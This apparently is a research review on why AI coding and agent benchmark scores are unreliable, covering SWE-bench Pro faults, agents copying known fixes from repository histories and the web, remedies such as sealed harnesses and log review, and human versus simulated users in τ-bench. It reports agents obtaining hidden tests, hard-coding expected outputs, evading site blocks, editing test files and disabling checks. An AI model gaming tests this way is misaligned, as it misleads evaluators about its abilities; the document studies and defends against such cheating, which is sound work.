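OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, although it had found some contamination there, rarer and milder than in Verified. Later evidence also suggests that the licences are only a partial barrier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites footnotes in two model announcements from the same year. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI adds a note to its score on Pro's public split that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic reports that its memorization screening flagged some problems in Pro too.

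*AgentSeal*, an audit published on the forum of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, uses a program to check where the 731 public tasks and their solutions appear online, without querying any model. The strongest evidence is 12 tasks whose content matches an index of code collections. The audit also uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes gives false matches, to check whether code is in The Stack v2. It reports that 76 "source repositories" are probably in The Stack v2, but the public tasks come from only 11 repositories, so the 76 are probably tasks.

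The audit also found text from the gold patches of 234 tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original. It concludes only that a model could have seen these answers and doesn't show that any model did, so the 32% is not a contamination rate. *AgentSeal* had no dates for the copies. Some may have appeared only after the benchmark did, for example in the files of people running it, and others may be mirrors of the original project.

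The audit found hidden test code in the public record of the original change for 148 tasks (20.2%). The true number is probably higher, because Deng and colleagues took the tests from the projects' own histories. An agent's developer could therefore study many of the tests without access to anything Scale keeps private.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Changes in test settings account for 18.5 of those 57 points. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort with the limits of $2 and 50 turns, and 41.8% at high effort without those limits.

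Developers also report scores from their own scaffolds. Morph reports 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex with OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% with Scale's. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But the page lacks several of the models with the highest scores elsewhere, so the lower figure does not show that the rest of the rise was an artefact. Some agents had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index for this reason in June 2026.

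OpenAI audited the tasks themselves. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first review, agents examined each task several times with access to the code, so they could run the tests and check whether nearby code made a missing detail clear. A researcher then made the final decision and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. In the second review, five software engineers examined each task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were found to be broken.

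Some tests required details that the task did not mention, some task descriptions left out necessary requirements, and other descriptions contradicted the tests. In a task from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, the description specifies one space before a vertical bar but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Morph cites a similar report about Navidrome, a music server, in which a written requirement calls for a function to return an empty value but the test expects the value "1". The original repair passes because it ignores the requirement. The requirements were meant to make the tasks fairer, but adding them also gave Scale's annotators another way to introduce errors.

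Weak tests that accept an incomplete repair, the remaining fault, raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the review by agents and a researcher did so in 4.1%. The other faults, which can make good work fail, affect about 23% to 25% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of those tasks and passed the rest would score about 75% to 77%, but the record was 80.3%. If OpenAI's labels are right, the agent with that record must have passed some of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required or been exposed to the original repairs.

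OpenAI did not review the 445 tasks that passed the filter as closely as the rest, so it may have missed some faults. It also has a stake in the result, because its best model scores 64.6% in Morph's list of developer-reported scores, against 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. Scale has since released a revised public set, which Morph describes as 642 validated tasks published on September 22, 2026. That is only 89 fewer than before, so if these are mostly the old tasks, Scale must have repaired many that OpenAI considered broken, or disagreed that they were broken.

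### Tasks newer than the model

Another way to hold tasks out is to keep collecting new ones. SWE-rebench, the source of the recent issues that Prathifkumar and colleagues used, has an automated pipeline that finds GitHub issues and turns them into tasks with working tests. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories, compared with 12 repositories for SWE-bench. It also gives a reason for fresh tasks besides contamination. Developers often build and adjust their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, so an agent can become fitted to that benchmark even if its model never saw the answers.

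Because the protection comes from the date, the tasks can be public. Anyone can inspect them and report faults, which is impossible with Scale's private tasks. However, a task is safe only for testing models trained before its repair was published, so fewer of the existing tasks are safe for each newer model. The evaluator also needs to know when a model's training data ends. Even if a task is recent, an agent with internet access may find the published repair during the test.

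Results are also hard to compare over time. If one model takes the January tasks and a later model takes the September tasks, a difference in score may reflect a difference in difficulty. Testing both models on the September tasks avoids this, but few tasks may be newer than both models. Even with all 294 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points in either direction.

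New tasks can have the same faults as old ones. OpenAI traces many of the faults in Pro to how such benchmarks are made. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every possible solution, and they often do so after a long discussion that the issue does not record. A pipeline that turns recent pull requests into tasks uses the same kind of material and leaves people less time to check it.

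### What secrecy costs

People outside Scale found the faults in the public part of Pro because they could read its tasks. They cannot read the 1,134 held-out and commercial tasks. Scale built all three parts by the same method, so the private tasks probably have similar faults. If the commercial tasks have more faults, that could explain part of the lower scores on private code.

Secret tasks also become less secret with use. To test a commercial model, the evaluator has to send the issue and parts of the code to the company that runs it. The company does not receive the gold patch or the hidden tests, but it can see the task and everything its model tried. It could solve the task itself and train on the solution. An agreement can forbid this, but outsiders cannot check that the company complies. Scale had to expose the startups' code this way to obtain the commercial scores. It can limit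 the exposure of a held-out set by rarely using it, but then Scale learns little from the set about current models.

AI companies now also report results on their own private tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported in February that OpenAI was building some, and Ganhotra describes one result. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for competitors and did not explain how it had checked the tasks. Such a test is hidden from everyone except the developer, whereas a held-out set is supposed to be hidden from the developer too.

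Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's owners did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also include a separate score for those alone. Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks.

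Owners of private benchmarks could follow most of the proposal without revealing any tasks, for example by publishing the number of faults of each kind. Readers would still have to trust the owner's count unless an independent reviewer had seen the tasks. For public benchmarks, auditors already have nearly everything the proposal requires. OpenAI published its totals for Pro but not its verdict on each task, so other developers cannot recalculate their scores on the 482 to 531 tasks it did not judge broken.

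## Answers found during the test: repository histories and the open web

A bug fix published after a model's training data ended can't be in that data, but an agent can still find the fix during the test. Suppose the training data ends in January, a project's maintainers fix a bug in March, and an evaluator uses the bug as a test task in June. By then the fix is on the project's public page and in its newer releases. It may also be in the agent's copy of the project, if the harness left the later history there.

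The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats run-time contamination as a separate problem from training contamination. Answers also leak from places other than the web and a project's history. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity tests, agents found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a settings file.

### Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro

In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, measured how much such leaks raise scores. Jain describes the experiment in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Reward hacking here means getting a run marked as passed without doing what the task was meant to test.

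Cursor first had a language model read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). The language model saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, including failed ones, the agent found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it took the fix from the project's history.

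The test environment sometimes led agents to search for a fix. One task, from another benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. In a few cases, agents found more than the fix. One found a web page that reproduced the benchmark's hidden tests and gold patches, and another obtained the test files and hard-coded the expected error message.

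Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, this harness replaces the project's history with a single saved version, and it restores the history only for grading. It also blocks the internet, except for package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

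Jain gives fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages. The table shows each model at its highest listed effort setting.

| SWE-bench Multilingual | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
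| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer 2.5 drops from ninth place to last. With about 300 tasks, a drop of three or four points for a single model could be chance, but all 18 scores were lower in the strict harness.

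Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models. The Claude results fit this, but GPT-5.5's score fell slightly less than GPT-5.4's at the same settings, and Jain acknowledges that the GPT models do not show the same increase. A fall in score also measures only indirectly how often an agent copies. Opus 4.6 may rarely have looked for fixes, or it may have looked up fixes that it could have written anyway. Cursor published the share of successes in which the agent retrieved the fix only for Opus 4.8 Max.

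### How much the copied fixes added to the score

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by much less than its share of copied fixes. It passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of those, copying accounts for about 401 passes, or 55 points of its score. If it could not have passed any of those 401 tasks without copying, it would have scored about 32% under the strict harness. It actually scored 73.0%, a loss of 14 points, or about 103 tasks. So it could apparently pass around three quarters of the 401 tasks without copying the fix.

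The estimate is rough because an agent's results vary between runs, and it may fail some tasks in the second run that it passed without help in the first. A pass in the strict harness also does not prove that the agent worked out the repair, since the model may have memorized it during training.

Some of the 103 lost tasks may not measure skill fairly either. If a faulty test requires a detail that the task leaves out, an agent that can no longer copy that detail may fail even if its repair is good.

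The 63% therefore describes how Opus 4.8 Max behaved in Cursor's setup, while the 14 points are a closer estimate of how much this behaviour raised its score. The strict score is more useful to a company that wants an agent to fix its own new bugs, since nobody has fixed those yet.

### Legitimate help and Cursor's interests

Programmers read a project's old changes to learn why the code is written as it is, and they look up documentation on the web. The strict harness removes both, so some of the fall could reflect the loss of legitimate help. Jain describes the gap as a proxy for the combined effect of closing the leaks, and notes that broad access is part of the task in some evaluations. The small change for Opus 4.6 suggests that an agent can do these tasks about as well without the history and the web. But this is only one model, and a newer one might make better use of documentation.

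In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) made a narrower change, deleting only the repository history that came later than the bug, and compared scores before and after. A programmer working on the bug at the time could not have seen those later versions, so deleting them removes no legitimate help. Their harness already blocked the internet during each task. They tested eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness.

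None of the eight models scored higher after the change. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0, or six tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each model only once under each condition, so the smaller falls could be noise. The fall for Opus 4.7 is larger than any that Jain reports for that model on the same benchmark, even though Cursor also closed off the web. The two groups used different harnesses and prompts, which can change how often an agent looks for an existing fix. Their results agree on the direction of the effect and its rough size for the strongest models.

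Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it has its own benchmark, CursorBench, built from private code. Jain recommends that kind of benchmark, so Cursor gains if readers lose trust in public ones. However, Cursor published results that reflect badly on its own model, which suggests that it was not only trying to discredit its rivals. Its model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat the model's standard score there as reliable.

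The drops in score also depend less on Cursor's judgement than the 63% figure does. The benchmark's usual grader produced the scores, while a language model produced the labels behind the 63%, and Jain doesn't mention anyone checking those labels by hand. Both results depend on the prompt, since the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

### What other evaluators found on coding tasks

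Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed the problem during a training run. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the SWE-bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. This would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so Poolside's evaluators read the records of its runs and found that the agent was taking fixes from the projects' repository histories.

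Poolside was training the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs and so makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in them. If the agent is rewarded after looking up the repair, training can make it look up repairs more often. Its score can then rise quickly without the model getting better at repairing code. Adams and colleagues do not give the model's score after they closed the leak, so readers cannot tell from their account how much of the 64% came from copying.

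After the later history was removed, agents still tried to download the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they turned to web archives, package registries and other sites that host code. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents and weaknesses in the repository histories of several other benchmarks.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found both kinds of leak when it set up its own runs of SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that took fixes from the repository history or from the projects' pages online. CAIS replaced the history with a single saved version and blocked five GitHub addresses. It did not publish scores from before these changes, so its runs confirm that agents copy fixes but do not measure the effect on scores.

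CAIS compared its sealed scores with the scores developers had announced. Using OpenAI's scaffold, it measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4, where OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 and 3.7 points below OpenAI's figures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's scaffold, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. These differences could come from settings or chance, and they don't suggest that leaks had raised these models' announced scores by anything close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost. The result for Opus 4.6 is consistent with Cursor's.

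CAISI found far fewer copied answers when it searched, in late 2025, the logs of evaluations it had already run for other purposes. On SWE-bench Verified, it had tested five models once on each of 498 tasks, with internet access so that the agents could install software. In two runs, both by OpenAI's o3, the agent passed after reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later versions in the history, but never at the actual fix.

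CAISI also reviewed Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the agent has to break into a system and find a secret text. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 used a published solution to pass three times and o3 did so once, while no other model did. Some models had more attempts at each task than others, so these counts should not be read as rates.

CAISI acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed some cases, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between two runs in 498 and 63% of successes. CAISI tested older models on a different benchmark, and Cursor's results suggest that a model's age matters, at least among the Claude models. An earlier experiment is consistent with this. According to CAISI's *Background*, an introduction to the log review, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common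 benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often.

Failed attempts were much more common than successes in CAISI's logs. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret text from clues in the task, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the test files, which had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. Such attempts do not raise a score, but they show which leaks an agent would use if it could.

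### Search agents

An agent that answers questions with a search engine can find a copy of the question along with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) by testing three search agents from Perplexity on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded the address of every page an agent retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

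On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the leaked dataset and submitted the leaked one.

The agents did better on the leaked questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the others, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. To check whether the leaked questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Blocking the site also revealed an effect on GPQA, where one agent had done no better on the leaked questions than on the rest but did worse on them without access to the copies.

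If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is only about half a point, because 3.4% of the questions are affected. Han and colleagues note that even small differences can decide which model leads on this benchmark. OpenAI's o3, for example, was 2.2 points ahead of o4-mini.

The true effect may be larger, because the check recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. To look for other sources, the researchers limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. The experiment cannot show whether they fell because the excluded pages contained copies and discussions of the questions or because those pages contained useful new information. The date filter also relied on information that some web pages lack.

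Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspected that the agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. In a later study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used language models to help inspect the logs of four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face to get the answer to their task.

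BrowseComp is harder to protect because it tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, so the evaluator cannot cut off web access. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it blocked a list of sites and searched automatically for cheating, but both measures missed some leaks. In March 2026 it corrected the scores in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, after an improved search of the logs flagged 11 answers from a test in which several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 questions. The agents still answered 8 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

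For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A similar correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly larger effect. In that model's multi-agent test, Anthropic flagged 11 answers and reran those questions. Five answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

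The 8 out of 11 for Opus 4.6 is close to the three quarters estimated from Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 Max, though 11 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. In both cases, the agent found answers to many problems that it could also solve honestly. The overall effect was tiny on BrowseComp and large on SWE-bench Pro, mainly because agents found leaked answers much less often on BrowseComp.

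### How well the remedies work

Blocking the agent's access to the answer is the most reliable remedy for coding tasks, and it has few drawbacks. CAISI found that agents in its evaluations mostly used the internet to install software, which an evaluator can do in advance. CAISI announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it would run its coding evaluations fully offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it planned to allow package installation and a short list of approved sites, because agents also had good reasons to consult documentation and a database of factored numbers.

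A sealed environment can still have gaps. Cursor left package registries open, and Jain calls this a best-effort control. A registry may hold a later release of the project that the agent is repairing, and Poolside's agents had searched registries for fixes. Zheng and colleagues found that their environment setup code removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages.

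Copies made before a benchmark was repaired can also still contain the leak. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed later history from its environments, but Cursor was using older copies. Adams and colleagues found the opposite problem in SWE-PolyBench, another coding benchmark. Its published environments were clean, but building new ones from the benchmark's code would bring the leak back. Someone comparing two scores therefore needs to know which copy of the environment each evaluator used.

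Blocking particular sites is weaker because it leaves open every site the evaluator did not think of. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the score gain from search, and they suspect that leaks elsewhere account for some of the rest. Some benchmark owners try to control copies by requiring users to request access to the dataset, and some add marker text so that AI developers can recognize the dataset and leave it out of training. But users with access uploaded open copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, sometimes with the marker removed.

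Blocklists can also interfere with the test. Poolside could not block GitHub entirely, because its harness needed the site to install software and run the grader. Its evaluators also wanted agents to be able to read the source code of the libraries a project uses, as programmers do. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires the agent to download a video from YouTube.

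Even a person reading the log may not be able to tell whether a search was legitimate. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to reconstruct a program that draws realistic images. It found a similar program on its author's website and used it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since relating a new problem to one already solved is an important part of programming.

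Instructions can settle some of these cases by telling the agent what counts as cheating. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-bench Pro tasks that forbade the agent to copy online solutions or use other parts of the project's history, which reduced the copying but did not stop it. The team behind Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks, saw much larger drops with a similar instruction on Terminal-Bench. Adams and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how well a model follows instructions. A model that obeys the rule may score lower than a worse programmer that ignores it.

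Rules can also forbid too much. In one cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI first told agents not to look up any additional details of a software weakness, although its staff thought it reasonable for agents to download the software and study it. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow that and to forbid only published analyses and attack code. It argues that evaluators should state only rules they intend to enforce, and should enforce them by checking the logs.

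There are too many logs for people to read, so evaluators use language models for most of the review. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models read each log, along with a list of known forms of cheating with examples, the result of the run and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case that CAISI counted as successful cheating. Giving the models the intended solution made them noticeably more reliable, because shortcuts are easier to recognize when the intended solution is known.

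A review of this kind can catch problems that sealing cannot. CAISI's search also found five SWE-bench Verified tasks that o4-mini had passed without a real repair. In one, a failed check stopped the program with an error, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the cause. The run involved no leak, so an offline harness would have counted it as a success.

However, the reviewers mostly find what somebody has told them to look for. Anthropic's corrections came from a second search of the same logs. Outsiders also need the logs, which many commercial agents do not provide. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* used Tongyi Deep Research for its main experiments partly because that agent's searches, visited pages and reasoning are all visible.

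Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a flagged run. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench require logs for all successful runs and give a zero to any in which the agent found the solution online, though submitters can contest the decision. Scoring these runs as zero removes the incentive to copy, but it can greatly understate an agent's ability. If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%, compared with the 73.0% it reached when it had to work without them. Anthropic's rerun of the 11 BrowseComp questions avoids this problem, but this approach requires more testing and a reliable way to block the leak.

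Terminal-Bench has a separate rule for developers who give their agents the answers, under which it removes the whole submission. It did this with one agent program that contained encrypted solutions and another whose developer said the test files had been included by accident. In such cases, the log of a single run may look normal to a reviewer who doesn't know what the developer installed beforehand.

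CAISI recommends publishing logs so that others can check the results. After users discovered the leak in SWE-bench's histories, they could check the logs of earlier submissions to see which ones it had affected. But logs can contain the answers to the tasks. Han and colleagues published all of their logs, but warned that sharing search logs can spread a benchmark's data further. CAISI suggests that benchmark owners release solutions only on request, and that evaluators with secret tasks publish logs for only a representative sample.

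## τ-bench with people in place of simulated users

In τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so an agent's score shows how well it deals with that model. In 2026 two groups of researchers hired people to play the same customers. In both studies the agent passed fewer tasks with people than it usually did with simulators. However, the gap varied widely between simulators, and the participants caused some of the failures.

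### The same agent with 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read the script for one of τ-bench's customers, played that customer in a chat window and then answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the benchmark's usual grader decided whether it had passed. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and four had extra training to imitate users or sound human.

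The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain that 14-point gap. Many of the other simulators came closer to the human figure.

The agent did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor understanding of their instructions, not to greater realism. One simulator, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

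GPT-5 rated whether each human participant had played the part properly and answered the survey with care, and Zhou and colleagues dropped conversations that scored below 80 out of 100. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 had accepted 36 of these, of which 34 were good, and rejected 6 good ones. The filter probably removed some failures caused by careless participants, so the human score might have been even lower without it.

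### What made the simulated customers easier

Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to compare how people and simulators wrote. The table shows the results for GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
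| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to help find the right one.

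Simulators also gave information earlier, which left the agent less to ask about. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

Zhou and colleagues also say that simulators are easier partly because they lack real frustration. Some participants complained, and one called the agent's refusal to waive a fee ridiculous. But on the same 50 tasks, only 1.3% of the participants' messages contained emotional or frustrated words, the same share as for GPT-5-mini, so frustration was too rare to explain much of the gap.

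The study did not vary one habit at a time, so it can't show which of them raised the scores. UserLM-8B complicates the explanation, because it packed nearly twice as many names, numbers and addresses into each message as people did, and the agent still did worse with it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that early information helps, from a benchmark of 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps. In each task the agent has to ask the user for something, such as which of two shirts to return. An agent built on GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask and 78.1% when it had all the user's information from the start. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question, but the gap is far larger than the one between people and simulators in τ-bench.

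### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI) that runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: communication style (D1), how the customer gives out information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Each is the average of several measures like those in the table above. For a measure with the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

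Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 if the two values are equal. For polite messages, GPT-4o's 49.0% against the human 15.3% gives a score of 48. For very short messages, 1.0% against 29.0% gives only 7.

The fifth score comes from the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far the agent's pass rate with a simulator is from its pass rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, according to how often the agent passed each task across all the simulators. The error is

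ECE = Σ (over bands b) (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where n_b is the number of tasks in the band, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the agent's pass rates in that band. The sixth score, Eval, covers the simulator's second job of rating the agent afterwards. It equals 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is then

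USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Zhou and colleagues scored people at 92.7 by comparing the groups of participants with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The calibration error is the most useful of the six scores for judging whether benchmark results are too high. The overall pass rate with a simulator can't differ from the rate with people by more than this error, though the error doesn't show which rate is higher. The error was below 0.12 for 13 of the 27 general-purpose simulators, so these simulators overstated the agent's success by less than 12 percentage points, if at all. The groups of participants differed from one another by an average of 0.081 because people and runs vary, so a simulator with an error of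 0.10 is only slightly further from a group of people than another group would be.

A simulator with a higher index can have a larger calibration error. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators and an error of 0.119. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index, 60.3, but its error was only 0.081, the same as between groups of people. Its writing was very unlike a person's, but the agent passed about as often with it as with people. Calibration error is therefore the better basis for choosing a simulator to estimate an agent's pass rate. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

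The study looked most closely at GPT-5.1's ratings. On a three-step scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

The participants often disagreed with the grader too. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. On some airline tasks, this grader also passes an agent that does nothing. The 63.6% pass rate with people therefore measures how often the database ended up as the script required, not how often customers got what they wanted.

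### A second study with participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. About 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played four customers from τ-bench's online shop. The agent was GPT-4o, chosen partly because it came out a month before τ-bench, so it could not have seen the tasks in training.

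Before recruiting anyone, Seshadri and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer.

| Model that played the customer | Average pass rate of the GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A developer could gain almost nine points without changing the agent. Results for each of the two Claude models varied by about 3.4 points between runs, so the gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Seshadri and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done its job better because it is more capable or because it had seen τ-bench in training. They did not run people on all 115 tasks, so nobody knows which of the four scores was closest to the truth.

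To choose 18 tasks for the human part of their study, Seshadri and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each task. They then picked three tasks that the agent had never passed, three that it had passed once, and so on up to five times, so the simulated pass rate on this set was 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the pass rate was 45.2%. This gap of 4.8 percentage points is much smaller than the largest ones in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

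The overall gap is small, but the gaps on some groups of tasks are larger and run in both directions. The calibration error, which Seshadri and colleagues calculated with almost the same formula, was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five with the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better than they are on moderately hard ones.

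The first half of that conclusion is weak, because five runs are too few to fix a task's difficulty. An agent that has a 20% chance of passing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. If Seshadri and colleagues had picked the tasks with no passes and run them again with the same simulator, some would have passed. As a rough guide, suppose that every pass rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely before the first run. The expected pass rate of a task that passed c of its five runs is then

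(c + 1) / 7

For tasks with no passes this gives 14%, so nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8% could have occurred without people. For tasks with three passes it gives 57%, so the same effect can explain only 3 points of the 21-point drop with people. The overstatement on moderate tasks needs another explanation, although it too depends on only three tasks and 15 simulated runs. With so few runs, the simulator's true pass rate on those tasks could easily be 10 points below 60%.

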